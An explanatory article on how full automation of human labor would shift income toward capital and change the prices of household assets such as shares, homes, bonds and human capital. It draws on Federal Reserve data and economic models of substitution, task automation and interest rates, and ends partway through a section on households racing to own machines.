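# How full automation of labor would change the value of household assets

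## What households own and what makes an asset's price change

Transformative automation is a hypothetical economy in which machines can do all, or nearly all, economically valuable work for less than human wages. Most families live mainly on wages, which together make up the labor share of national income. The rest, the capital share, goes to the owners of companies, land, buildings and machines. If employers no longer had a reason to hire people, almost all income would go to those owners, and how well a household did would depend on which assets it held and how their value changed.

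Economists can work out the consequences of full substitution of human labor without forecasting that it will happen. Full substitution is a much stronger assumption than the automation of many jobs, since partial automation can make the remaining human tasks more valuable and raise the wages of people who do them.

### The household balance sheet

On June 30, 2026, American households owned assets worth $217.8 trillion and owed $21.9 trillion, according to the Federal Reserve's quarterly summary, *Recent Developments* (2026). The figures include nonprofit organizations, which own a small part of the total.

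| Item | Trillions of dollars | Percent of assets |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate shares | 74.0 | 34 |
| Owner-occupied homes | 49.8 | 23 |
| Deposits and money market funds | 20.3 | 9 |
| Unincorporated businesses | 16.8 | 8 |
| Defined-benefit pension entitlements | 16.7 | 8 |
| Other nonfinancial assets, such as cars | 14.5 | 7 |
| Other financial assets | 13.5 | 6 |
| Bonds and other debt securities | 12.2 | 6 |
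| **Total assets** | **217.8** | **100** |
| Mortgages | −14.0 | −6 |
| Consumer credit | −5.1 | −2 |
| Other debt | −2.8 | −1 |
| **Net worth** | **195.9** | **90** |

Some of these categories are broader or narrower than their names suggest. According to the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts* page, corporate shares include stakes in privately held corporations as well as listed ones, so a family firm counts as "shares" if it is incorporated and as an unincorporated business if it is not. Defined-benefit pensions, in which an employer promises a set payment, have their own category. A defined-contribution pension consists of investments in the worker's name, which are already counted under shares and bonds. Social Security, the state pension, is not included because the government pays it out of current taxes and no household owns a fund behind it.

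Homes were a larger item than shares at the end of 2022, when households had $41.9 trillion in homes and $38.6 trillion in shares. By mid-2026, shares had nearly doubled in value, while homes had gained less than a fifth. By the measure in Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026), shares made up a record 33% of household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27% at the peak of the internet boom in early 2000. All these figures predate the share sell-off of late 2026.

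Ownership is so uneven that national totals describe few families. *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026) gives the Fed's estimates for the second quarter of 2026. The top 1% held 32.5% of net worth, the next 9% held 36.4%, the next 40% held 28.8%, and the poorest half held 2.3%.

The top tenth of households holds 88% of the shares that households own outside retirement accounts, according to Liverance's *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead* (2026). The top 1% alone owns about 51% of all equities and funds, according to Beren.

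Homes and retirement accounts matter more to households between the 50th and 90th wealth percentiles. These households owned $22.2 trillion of real estate at the end of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Real Estate Held by the 50th to 90th Wealth Percentiles* (2026). That was about 46% of all owner-occupied property, far more than their share of net worth. They also held 39.5% of defined-contribution pensions in early 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements Held by the 50th to 90th* (2026).

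The poorest half of households held $3.4 trillion in total financial assets in the first quarter of 2026, roughly 2.4% of the national total (Federal Reserve, *Financial Assets Held by the Bottom 50%*, 2026). Most of this group's wealth is in mortgaged homes, and a mortgage magnifies the effect of price changes on the owner's equity. A family that owes $240,000 on a $300,000 house loses all its equity if the price drops by a fifth. The poorest half's share of national wealth was 4.1% in 1992 and less than 1% after the housing crash of the late 2000s. Renters have no home equity, and their median net worth in the Fed's 2025 survey of families was $10,600, compared with $458,900 for homeowners (FitzGerald, *Homeowners Are Worth $458,900. Renters Are Worth $10,600*, 2026).

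The group shares are estimates. The Federal Reserve surveys families every three years and projects their balance sheets forward in between, according to its *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview*. It released the 2025 survey only in October 2026, so the shares for mid-2026 probably rest on projections from the 2022 survey. The broad ranking is reliable, but quarterly changes of a few tenths of a point mean little.

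Between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, the average Canadian household in the poorest 40% by wealth gained C$3,823 in real estate, C$3,739 in financial assets and C$893 in consumer goods, according to Statistics Canada's *Change in average net worth for lowest two wealth quintiles*. Its debts grew by C$6,784, about four fifths of those gains, so its net worth rose by C$1,672. In the United States, rising share values accounted for $10.7 trillion of the $12.8 trillion increase in total household net worth in the second quarter of 2026. The Canadian figures cover only poorer households while the US figures cover all households, so the contrast probably has more to do with how wealthy the households are than with which country they live in.

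### Human capital

The largest asset of most working households is human capital, which no official balance sheet includes. Human capital is the present value of a person's future wages, or the sum that would pay out the same income if invested today. A worker cannot sell it, spread it across several investments or leave it to heirs, but lenders rely on it whenever they grant a mortgage based on a salary.

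Suppose a household headed by a 35-year-old earns $70,000 a year and expects the same pay, after inflation, for 30 years. Those wages are worth about $1.37 million today at a discount rate of 3%, or about $960,000 at 6%, which allows for more risk. The median American family's net worth in 2025 was $216,900, according to a survey cited in *The Wealth Split Is Now the Housing Split* (Kaufman, 2026). For families headed by someone under 35, it was about $33,000, according to Compound Ladder's *55 Net Worth & Wealth Statistics Every American Should Know* (2026). At either discount rate, this household's future wages are worth several times the typical family's net worth.

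Now suppose machines end those wages after ten years. At 3%, the household's human capital falls from $1.37 million to about $600,000. The loss of roughly $775,000 is more than three times the median family's entire net worth, and no plausible rise in the value of a small retirement account would cover it. A household aged 60 with the same pay and five years left to work has human capital of about $320,000 and loses none of it, because it would retire before the machines arrived. Households around that age also tend to own more, with a median net worth of about $411,000 between ages 55 and 64.

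The loss would therefore fall hardest on people with the fewest other assets. Walsh (2026) reports in *Young Adults Hold a Shrinking Share of the Nation's Wealth* that young adults hold 2% of American wealth and seniors 46%. Some human capital might keep its value even under full automation, since customers may go on paying for human singers or priests, but few households could count on that income.

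*Life-Cycle Risk-Taking with Personal Disaster Risk*, by Nicodano, Bagliano and Fugazza, models a smaller version of this loss, in which workers face a small chance of disability or long-term unemployment. When workers do not know how much of their human capital such a disaster would destroy, they take less investment risk early in their careers, even though most of them never suffer one. The model matches how American investors of different ages behaved between 1992 and 2016 only when it includes this uncertainty. One worker's disability does not affect share prices, but a technology that ended wages everywhere could raise profits at the same time, in which case shares would partly insure the workers who owned them.

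Expectations alone can change behavior well before any wages disappear. *Rethinking Investments in Human Capital in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Palazzo, 2026) models people choosing a line of training without knowing how AI will affect it, and fits the model to US employment projections. In the model, people who dislike risk avoid the most uncertain path, and employment there falls by up to 7%.

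### The present-value formula

The calculation that turns future wages into a sum today works for any asset. A buyer pays for the income the asset will bring and marks down each payment according to how long it takes to arrive. If the income grows at a steady rate forever, the price is

P = D / (r − g)

- P is the price today.
- D is the income the owner expects over the next year: a company's payments to shareholders, a field's rent, or the rent that homeowners save by living in their own house, less upkeep.
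- r is the discount rate, which is the real interest rate (the interest rate after subtracting expected inflation) plus a risk premium, the extra return buyers require for an asset that does badly when they are poor.
- g is the yearly growth of the income, also after inflation.

The formula is the sum of an endless series. The first payment is worth D/(1 + r) today, the second D(1 + g)/(1 + r)², and each later one is (1 + g)/(1 + r) times the one before. If r is greater than g, the payments shrink in present value and the series adds up to D/(r − g). If g equaled or exceeded r, the sum would be infinite, so g cannot stay that high forever in a market with finite prices.

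Suppose a share will pay $4 next year, with r at 6% and g at 2%. Its price is 4/0.04, or $100. If buyers come to expect 3% growth, the price rises to $133, even though next year's payment is still $4. If the discount rate then rises to 7%, the price falls back to $100. Automation could raise growth and interest rates together. Because the price depends on the gap between r and g, raising both equally leaves it unchanged unless D also rises.

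How easily others can copy an asset affects g, the growth rate of its income. If rivals can build a machine more cheaply each year, its rental income might shrink by 6% a year. With g at −6%, an asset that pays $4 next year is worth only $33. Rivals can't make more land in the center of a city, so the income from a plot there can keep growing.

The price also depends on how secure the owner's claim is. If the owner of the $100 share has a 2% chance each year of losing it without compensation, the price falls to roughly $65. A permanent 25% tax on the payments reduces D to $3 and the price to $75.

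Constant growth is a simplification. During a transition to full automation, income might grow very fast for a decade and then slow down, and a careful buyer would value each year's income separately. The same factors would still affect the price. Prices also respond to expected income, so an asset's price can rise or fall years before machines replace any workers.

### Three meanings of "gain"

An asset's owner can gain in income, price or share of total wealth. Income is what the asset yields each year. Price here means price in consumption goods, or how much food, medicine or travel the owner could buy by selling the asset. This price doubles if the asset's dollar price stays the same while the dollar prices of all consumption goods halve. Share of total wealth is the asset's value divided by the value of everything households own.

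The three can move in different directions. For example, three assets might each pay $4 a year and cost $100 in an economy whose total wealth is $1,000. Automation then raises the discount rate from 6% to 12% and the growth rate of all three incomes from 2% to 4%, while firms build so many new machines that total wealth doubles to $2,000. Dollar amounts are adjusted for inflation.

| Asset | Yearly income | Price | Share of total wealth |
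|---|---|---|---|
| Each asset before | $4 | $100 | 10% |
| A after | $20 | $250 | 12.5% |
| B after | $12 | $150 | 7.5% |
| C after | $6 | $75 | 3.8% |

Asset A gains on every measure. Asset B produces three times as much income, and its owner could sell it and buy 50% more with the proceeds than before. But the owner has a smaller share of the economy, because most of the new wealth is in machines that other people own. Asset C produces 50% more income but sells for 25% less.

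Whether an asset's income, price or share of total wealth matters most depends on the household. A retired couple who live on dividends and never sell care mostly about income. A worker who must sell investments to replace lost wages depends on the price. Share of total wealth matters most to people who want something in fixed supply, such as a house on a particular street, because they have to outbid others whose wealth has grown.

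The total value of American homes rose by 14% between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025. Consumer prices rose by about 3.6% a year between the two most recent family surveys, according to the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026). At that rate, the total value of homes rose by less than 3% after inflation, and part of that gain came from newly built houses. Over the same three years, homes fell from 26% of household assets to under 24%, as the value of shares rose faster.

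## How full automation shifts income from wages to owners

In developed countries, the capital share of national income has historically ranged from 20 to 40%, according to Trammell and Patel's essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*. They argue that full automation would push it toward 100%. Whether they are right depends mostly on how readily machines can replace people in production.

### The production function

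Economists often describe production with a formula in which capital and labor can replace each other to some fixed degree:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

- Y is total output, K the amount of capital and L the amount of labor.
- a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight capital has in production.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution, or how readily one input replaces the other. Above 1, capital and labor are gross substitutes. Below 1, they are gross complements, like hammers and hands.

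In a competitive market, a unit of capital earns what one more unit would add to output, which works out to aK^(ρ−1)Y^(1−ρ). Multiplying by K gives all capital income, and dividing by Y gives the capital share, a(K/Y)^ρ. The labor share is (1 − a)(L/Y)^ρ by the same steps. Dividing one by the other gives

capital share / labor share = [a/(1 − a)] × (K/L)^ρ

If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, and adding capital per worker reduces the capital share. Each extra machine is so much less useful than the last that owners as a group earn a smaller part of output. If σ is above 1, extra machines lose usefulness slowly enough that the capital share rises.

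Suppose capital receives 40% of income and labor 60%, so the ratio of capital income to labor income is two thirds. Capital per worker then rises tenfold while the number of workers stays the same. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, so the ratio falls to a tenth of its earlier value and the capital share falls to about 6%. At an elasticity of 2, ρ is 0.5, so the ratio is multiplied by the square root of ten and the capital share rises to about 68%. The last three columns show amounts relative to their levels before the increase.

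| Elasticity | Capital share | Output | Total wages | Income per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 1.6 times | 2.4 times | 0.02 times |
| 1 | 40% | 2.5 times | 2.5 times | 0.25 times |
| 2 | 68% | 3.5 times | 1.9 times | 0.59 times |
| Perfect substitutes | 87% | 4.6 times | unchanged | unchanged |

A falling labor share is therefore compatible with rising wages. At an elasticity of 2, labor's share drops from 60% to 32%, yet workers earn almost twice as much because output has more than tripled. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of the economic models, compares robots with immigrants. If immigrants have the same skills as existing workers, wages return to their original level once firms have added equipment for the larger workforce. If their skills differ, the two groups gain from trading with each other, and total wages for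 the existing workers rise.

Better robots can lower wages by drawing capital away from workers. Trammell and Korinek illustrate this with an economy with two sectors, one run entirely by robots and one in which people use equipment. When robots become more efficient, investors move capital into the robot sector, which leaves workers in the other sector with less equipment. If equipment accounts for a third of income in the human sector, productivity there must grow more than half as fast as robot efficiency for wages to rise.

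Most evidence puts today's elasticity of substitution between capital and labor at or below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labor in the US economy. They also note that, among technologically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in his 2013 book on inequality that the elasticity was above 1, largely because Britain and France had less capital and a lower capital share in the middle of the 20th century. Trammell and Patel think heavy regulation of capital in those decades could explain that pattern.

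Trammell and Patel also argue that if capital could already replace labor, machines could multiply without more workers, and each improvement in technology would permanently raise the growth rate. Growth in the richest countries has instead been roughly steady. Trammell and Patel therefore expect full automation to be a break with the past, because machines would go from needing workers to replacing them.

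Even heavily automated industries still depend on people further up the supply chain. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell said that capital receives only about half of the income from American computer and electronic products once the count includes the workers who made the machines and parts. Full automation would raise capital's share to 100% for at least some goods. Such a jump is hard to predict from past estimates of the elasticity, because they all come from economies where every supply chain included human workers.

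### Automation one task at a time

A single elasticity for the whole economy hides which work machines take over and in what order. Economists use task models to study this. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, set out a simple one:

1. Output requires many tasks that are gross complements, so a shortage of any one of them holds back the total.
2. People do every task that machines cannot do. Once machines can do a task, one unit of capital does the work of one unit of labor.
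3. Machines can do a fraction β of the tasks. Firms spread their capital evenly over these, with K/β units on each, and workers spread over the rest, with L/(1 − β) units on each.
4. Each input again earns what one more unit of it would add to output, which gives

capital share / labor share = [β/(1 − β)]^(1/σ) × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

Here σ measures how easily one task can replace another, and it is below 1. The first term grows as machines take over more tasks. The second shrinks as capital accumulates, because automated goods become cheaper and people spend a smaller share of their income on them.

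For example, suppose σ is 0.5, machines do two thirds of all tasks, and there are six units of capital per worker. Capital then receives 40% of income. If machines become able to do three quarters of the tasks and the amount of capital stays the same, the capital share rises to 60% and wages fall by about a fifth. If firms then build machines until capital per worker is 2.25 times its original level, the capital share returns to 40% and wages are 78% higher than at the start. Income per machine first rises by 78%, when the new tasks become automatable, then falls to about a fifth below its original level as firms add machines.

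Wages therefore depend on how fast firms automate tasks relative to how fast they build machines. Aghion and colleagues simulate an economy in which firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. The automated fraction approaches 100% but never reaches it, and capital's share of income settles at around one third. Labor keeps the other two thirds because workers move into a shrinking set of essential tasks, which become much more expensive relative to everything else.

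### The speed of automation

That outcome requires automation to be slow enough for capital to grow as fast as output. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, the ratio of capital to yearly output settles at s/(g + δ), where s is the fraction of output invested, g the growth rate and δ the rate at which capital wears out. If σ is 0.5, output grows at twice the rate at which firms automate the remaining tasks, and the capital share settles at (g + δ)/s.

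Suppose people invest 20% of output and 5% of capital wears out each year. If firms automate 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by 2% a year and capital ends up with 35% of income. If they automate 4%, output grows by 8% a year and capital's share is 65%. If they automate 7.5%, capital's share approaches 100%, even though some tasks always remain that only people can do. Capital cannot grow fast enough to make the automated goods cheap, so its owners keep earning a high return.

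If firms automate more than 7.5% of the remaining tasks each year, the labor share goes to zero, but wages at first keep rising. Above 15%, capital becomes so scarce relative to labor that workers have to compete with machines for the same tasks, and a worker earns no more than a machine that does the same work. These thresholds are based on the simplifying assumption that one unit of capital in a fully automated economy produces one unit of output a year. More productive machines would raise the thresholds.

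Even if almost all income goes to capital, some owners may gain much more than others. Financial frictions, such as high fees or limited access to some investments, can leave some savers with lower returns. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) cites Bond and Kremens (2023) as studying how unequal frictions of this kind shape the distribution of income and wealth as automation nears completion.

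Lasting differences in returns affect how the capital share is divided among owners. If two households start with equal wealth and reinvest everything, one earning 8% a year and the other 4%, the first will have twice as much as the second after about 18 years. Trammell and Patel expect such differences to persist because finding and managing good investments has fixed costs, which large investors can spread over more money. The largest American university endowments, for instance, earned unusually high returns between 1980 and 2010. Workers who try to replace their wages by saving would typically earn the lower returns.

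Fast automation could also undermine its own funding, because workers' savings pay for some of the new machines and shrink if wages fall. Edhan and Hellman work out when machine owners' savings alone would cover all further investment, a point they call breakaway. Automation can help an economy reach breakaway even if it slightly lowers total output, because it moves income from workers to owners, which increases owners' savings.

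### When the labor share goes to zero

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model how wages change if machines can do increasingly complex tasks over time. They prefer to measure a task's complexity by how much computing a machine needs to do it. If there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be and enough of them are very complex, wages may rise forever. If there is a limit, workers and machines eventually become interchangeable in every task, and wages collapse no matter how much people save.

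Wages can also collapse before full automation. Once there is less capital for each automated task than labor for each remaining one, firms start using people for tasks that machines could do, and pay them what it would cost to use a machine. In one of Korinek and Suh's simulations, a burst of automation causes this even though many difficult tasks are not yet automated. Wages collapse, then recover and rise with output once firms have built enough machines to make labor scarce again.

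The simulations with full automation have no such recovery. Korinek and Suh assume that full automation takes 20 years in one case and 5 years in another. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) reports that growth in the 20-year case climbs to 18% a year while the labor share falls sharply, and that the 5-year case reaches high growth sooner. With business as usual, output grows by about 2% a year and wages keep pace.

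In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) reaches a milder conclusion about wages but the same conclusion about the labor share. He divides work into bottlenecks, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which need not. Producing energy and delivering goods are probably bottlenecks, while arts and hospitality may be supplementary. If computing power keeps growing and machines can in principle do everything, firms eventually automate every bottleneck. They may leave some supplementary work to people because computing power is worth more elsewhere.

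After full automation, a worker's pay cannot exceed the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. If a machine can do a job with $20 of computing an hour, no employer will pay a person $25. This limit stays in place as computing power grows, so wages become an ever smaller share of total income. According to Restrepo, a human brain performs perhaps 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second, and all the world's computers together perform about 10^21. One long-run estimate for total computing power is 10^54, which would make the brainpower of several billion people negligible by comparison.

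Restrepo also proves that total wages in his model never fall below their level before automation, although some groups of workers can lose. Workers could always form a separate zone without the new machines and produce what they did before, so in an efficient economy they must earn at least that much without leaving. The proof requires that people and computing power be the only scarce inputs. The model's economy has no computing power before automation, so workers leaving for the separate zone need to bring only their skills. Real workers would also need land, energy and equipment, and they would have to outbid the owners of machines for them. Restrepo's assumption about scarce inputs largely explains why total wages don't fall in his model but collapse in Korinek and Suh's, and it is the less realistic one for an economy that already relies on capital.

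In all of these models, the labor share goes to zero if machines can do every task on which growth depends and the supply of machines keeps growing. It can also go to zero before machines can do all of those tasks, if automation permanently outpaces the building of machines. It stays well above zero if people remain essential to some tasks and capital accumulates fast enough to make everything else cheap.

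### Machines, fixed factors and protected profits

The models mostly treat all capital as the same, but the household assets described above are more varied. How their prices change depends largely on whether others can produce more of the same asset.

The price of reproducible capital, such as robots, chips, data centers and buildings, cannot stay above its replacement cost, which is the cost of making an equally useful item today. For example, ignoring wear, a machine that costs $100 to build and earns $6 a year provides the 6% return that investors require. If automation doubled its earnings to $12 and buyers expected that to last, they would pay $200 for it. Firms could then profit by building more machines for $100 each, and they would do so until earnings fell back to $6 and the price to $100, so owners would gain only while machines were in short supply.

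Korinek and Suh expect this pattern for computing power, which could earn very high returns for a while and then no more than other capital, though they say the adjustment could take a long time. According to Patel, renting Nvidia's H100 AI chip costs more in 2026 than it did three years earlier, even though better chips have come out since and the world has far more computing power. Factories for advanced chips take years to build, and in the meantime the owners of existing chips can earn much more than the chips cost to make.

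Falling replacement costs can make owners of old machines worse off even as the capital share rises. If better methods cut the cost of building the $100 machine to $40, competition reduces its earnings to $2.40 a year and its price to $40. If the number of machines grows from 1,000 to 100,000, their combined income rises from $6,000 to $240,000 a year, but someone who owned one of the original machines and never bought another loses 60% of both income and wealth. In the production function at an elasticity of 2, the capital share likewise rises from 40% to 68% while income per unit of capital falls by 41%. Most of the new capital income goes to those who paid for the new machines.

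New technology can also make old equipment useless before it wears out. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) includes this effect in a model of households with different skills and wealth. In its pessimistic scenario, capital loses 6% of its value a year without automation and about 18% at the level of automation that firms choose. The economy ends up with less capital than it would have had without automation, even though technology is more productive. Bayraktar chose the rate of obsolescence as a stress test and did not estimate it from data. He also fixes the price of a unit of capital at one, so automation in the model can change what capital earns but not its price.

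A higher discount rate can also raise owners' income without raising the price of their assets. If investors come to require a return of 12% a year instead of 6%, a machine that costs $100 to build has to earn $12 a year before anyone will build another. Its owner then has twice the income, but the machine's price is still $100.

Fixed factors such as land differ from reproducible capital because nobody can make more of them when their price rises. If machines and workers both need land and machines become abundant, landowners can charge more for it, and no replacement cost limits its price. Trammell and Korinek show that if machines cannot easily replace the fixed factor, its share of income eventually rises to 100%, leaving almost nothing for labor and reproducible capital. In their more moderate case, land keeps a constant 5% of income, and full automation raises the share of reproducible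 capital from 33% to 95%. Landowners would still do well in that case, since their 5% would come from a much larger economy.

Trammell and Korinek think the more extreme case is unlikely in the foreseeable future. Less than 5% of income currently goes to owners of natural resources, and that share is not clearly rising. People use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. The metals needed for electronics exist in low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust, so miners could extract more of them with enough energy.

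Technology also changes which inputs are scarce. Korinek (2024) points out in *The Economics of Transformative AI* that land was the scarce input before the Industrial Revolution, and that population, and with it the supply of labor, grew until the land could feed no more people. Machines then made labor the scarce input, and wages rose about twentyfold in advanced economies. If intelligent machines make labor abundant again, land, raw materials and perhaps energy could become relatively more valuable. For investors, energy is less certain than land because machines can build more power plants but can't create more land in a particular place.

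Firms with protected profits own something that competitors cannot legally or practically copy, such as a patent, a secret method or an exclusive license. These firms can be worth far more than their equipment, because competitors can reproduce the machines but not the profits. The extra value depends on how large the protected profits are and how long they last. At a discount rate of 6%, $10 million a year in protected profits is worth about $115 million if the protection lasts 20 years and $42 million if it lasts five.

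Automation could make such profits larger but shorter-lived. In some of the models that Trammell and Korinek review, an innovator earns profits only until someone else finds a better method. If machines do the research and new methods arrive faster, each one is profitable for less time. In the example above, a firm whose profits double to $20 million but whose protection shrinks from 20 years to five would lose more than a quarter of its extra value. Firms that own something other than a technology, such as a mineral deposit or a government license, would face less of this risk.

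Most household assets combine these categories. A house is a reproducible building on a fixed piece of land. A share in a company is a claim on its machines, any protected profits it has, and sometimes land. The same rise in the capital share could therefore affect two households very differently, even if they own the same amount of capital.

### Work that customers want a person to do

People might remain scarce in a way that machines cannot change. In the interview with Patel, Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, describes a "relational sector," where part of a product's value comes from human involvement. He thinks it could include much more than performers. A medical practice might automate its paperwork, insurance claims and even diagnoses, while patients still pay extra for a doctor who delivers the news and supports them. The doctor's job would then survive even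 though machines did most of its tasks.

Imas and his colleagues tested the idea with an art print that people paid real money for. When only one copy existed, buyers valued it much more if a person had made it than if AI had. When there were 500 copies, the price of the human-made print fell a lot, but the price of the AI print did not change. Imas concludes that buyers were paying for a connection with the artist. The result supports his view that people value human work for its own sake, but it suggests that the premium is easily lost. A singer who sells millions of recordings may not offer the kind of connection these buyers paid for.

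The production function can also describe how people divide their spending between human services and automated goods. Suppose they spend 10% of their income on human services, and automated goods then become 100 times as plentiful while the supply of human services stays the same. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5, people soon have all the automated goods they want, and the share they spend on human services rises to 92%. If the elasticity is 2, that share falls to about 1%. In the first case, the labor share would rise even though machines could produce everything except human services.

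Computing is an example of such satiation. The number of transistors has grown enormously, but the share of the economy spent on computing has been shrinking, according to work by Charles Jones that Patel cites. Trammell jokes that Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip performance, means the value of a computation halves every 18 months because people are running out of uses for it. Patel thinks AI may have reversed the decline, since smarter models give people more reason to buy computing power. The higher rent for old chips fits that explanation.

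Trammell nevertheless expects the labor share to fall toward zero, because automated production will keep offering new kinds of goods. He imagines that an economist in medieval Mongolia, told about future automation, might predict that people would soon have enough horses, yogurt and yurts and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people found many other things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible part of spending. Imas accepts that the labor share will go to zero if new varieties of automated goods appear fast enough and the variety of human services does not grow at the same rate. Trammell accepts that this may or may not happen.

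Restrepo doubts that customers will insist on a person when the alternative is much better. He imagines an AI therapist that is always available, knows the patient perfectly and combines the abilities of the best human therapists. He adds that few parents would refuse superior medical care for a sick child because it lacked a human touch. His argument is strongest where customers care about a result, such as a cure, and weaker for sports or religious services, where the identity of the person is much of what people pay for. Korinek and Suh also consider that societies might reserve some jobs for people, such as judges and priests. With enough of these jobs, wages in their model keep growing even after machines could do all the work.

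Human services could also keep their customers and still become a tiny part of the economy. Trammell and Korinek note that people still spend money on horses and sailboats, even though cars and motorboats have replaced them for most uses. Total spending on them has gone up and down without approaching zero, while the economy has grown many times over. Imas argues that human workers differ from horses because customers value the person as well as the result. How much customers would pay for a human worker in a much richer economy is largely unknown. Imas says economists lack data even on how demand for today's services responds to price, and he proposes asking customers what they would pay for the same service with and without a human in each task.

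## Interest rates, bonds and fixed-rate debt

In most models of full automation, output grows several times faster than it does today. Growth that fast would probably change the real interest rate, which helps set the price of every asset through the formula P = D/(r − g). The standard theory predicts that the rate would rise steeply, and bonds would then lose more value than almost any other household asset. However, bond prices have tended to rise when AI companies release new models.

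### Why expected growth raises interest rates

People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now. Economists express this as

r = ρ + γg

- r is the real interest rate on a safe loan.
- ρ is impatience, or how much less people value consumption for each year they have to wait.
- γ is how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. At 1, someone who consumes twice as much values an extra dollar half as much. At 2, they value it a quarter as much.
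- g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. For an asset whose income grows with the economy, it is also the g in the price formula.

To derive the equation, suppose a household consumes c this year and c(1 + g) next year, and an extra dollar of consumption is worth c^(−γ) to it. Saving a dollar costs the household c^(−γ) now. Next year the household gets back 1 + r dollars, each worth [c(1 + g)]^(−γ)/(1 + ρ) from today's point of view. It has no reason to save more or less when the cost equals the benefit:

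1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^γ

For small rates, this is close to r = ρ + γg. At a lower interest rate, people would try to borrow against their future wealth, and too few savers would be willing to lend to them until the rate rose.

The table shows what happens if ρ is 1% and expected growth rises permanently from 2% to 10%. The zero-coupon bond makes a single payment of $1 after 30 years. All amounts are adjusted for inflation, and the example leaves out risk premiums.

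| γ | Growth | Real interest rate | Price of the 30-year bond | Price of an asset whose income grows with the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 3% | 41 cents | 100 times yearly income |
| 1 | 10% | 11% | 4 cents | 100 times yearly income |
| 2 | 2% | 5% | 23 cents | 33 times yearly income |
| 2 | 10% | 21% | 0.3 cents | 9 times yearly income |

If γ is 1, the bond loses about nine tenths of its value, while the growing asset keeps its price because the interest rate and the growth rate both rise by 8 percentage points. If γ is 2, the interest rate rises by twice as much as the growth rate, and the growing asset's price falls by almost three quarters. Its yearly income would have to rise to 3.7 times its old level to offset that fall.

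A risk of human extinction also raises interest rates, because people don't benefit from savings if they die before spending them. A 2% chance of extinction each year has the same effect as 2 more percentage points of impatience. If γ is 1, the growing asset would then be worth only 33 times its income.

Uncertainty about growth lowers interest rates, because people save more when they fear a bad outcome. If growth varies randomly from year to year with a standard deviation of σ, the formula gains the term −½γ(γ + 1)σ². With γ at 2, a standard deviation of 2% lowers the interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, and one of 10% lowers it by 3 percentage points.

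### Evidence on growth and real rates

In *AGI and the EMH*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) used this theory to ask whether investors expected advanced AI. They pointed out that expecting either explosive growth or extinction would raise long-term real interest rates, which were low at the time. So investors either thought such AI was decades away or were badly mispricing bonds.

In a longer paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), the same economists tested the link between growth and interest rates. Earlier researchers had mostly estimated real rates by subtracting a statistical forecast of inflation from ordinary bond yields. Chow and colleagues instead used inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices, from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher real rates in these countries tended to be followed by faster growth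 over the next 10 to 20 years. They found a similar link using professional forecasts of inflation from 89 countries over about 30 years.

The economists later retitled the paper *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* and revised it again in June 2026. The new version still finds that medium-term real rates are higher where people expect faster growth and where growth turns out to be faster. Its appendix lists exceptions, including models in which consumers are shortsighted or new kinds of goods keep appearing. If future goods are different enough from today's, an extra dollar may still be worth a lot to rich people, which gives them more reason to save.

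Chow and colleagues consider share prices a much poorer guide than interest rates to what investors expect from AI. Extinction would make shares worthless, while faster growth would raise companies' future profits but also the rate at which investors discount them. Which effect is larger depends on γ, as in the table above.

Longer historical data give the theory less support. *Why so low for so long?* (Borio, Disyatat and colleagues, 2019) covers 19 countries back to 1870 and finds some of the expected relationships in the last 30 years, but not over the whole period. Lasting shifts in real rates coincided with changes in how countries ran monetary policy. Real rates are harder to measure in the older data because inflation-linked bonds do not go back nearly that far. None of these countries has grown by 10% a year for decades at the technological frontier, so any estimate for full automation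 extrapolates far beyond the data.

If growth changes by a smaller amount, other forces could easily outweigh AI's effect on interest rates. Rachel (2025) estimates that the natural real rate, which keeps the economy in balance, is between 0 and 1.2% and will drift down slightly. AI is one of several forces that could raise it, but he thinks a few would have to act together to return it to its pre-2008 level. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI increases the demand for capital, while longer lives lead people to save more for retirement. The extra saving has the larger effect, so the interest rate falls.

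### A race to own the machines

Households might also save to secure a share of the income that workers lose to automation. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households competing for this share. In the model, transformative AI replaces all workers on the day it arrives, and their former wages go to the owners of capital, which does not include bonds. In the main case, a household with 10% more capital than average on that day receives 10% more of the AI labor.

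Maresca takes the likely arrival dates from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the forecasting site Metaculus, whose forecasts put more weight on the near future. The table shows interest rates in the first year, before the AI arrives.

| Arrival forecast | Race | One-year rate | 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | No | 3.05% | 7.21% |
| Cotra | Yes | 9.85% | 12.22% |
| Metaculus | No | 3.07% | 5.66% |
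| Metaculus | Yes | 16.34% | 12.47% |

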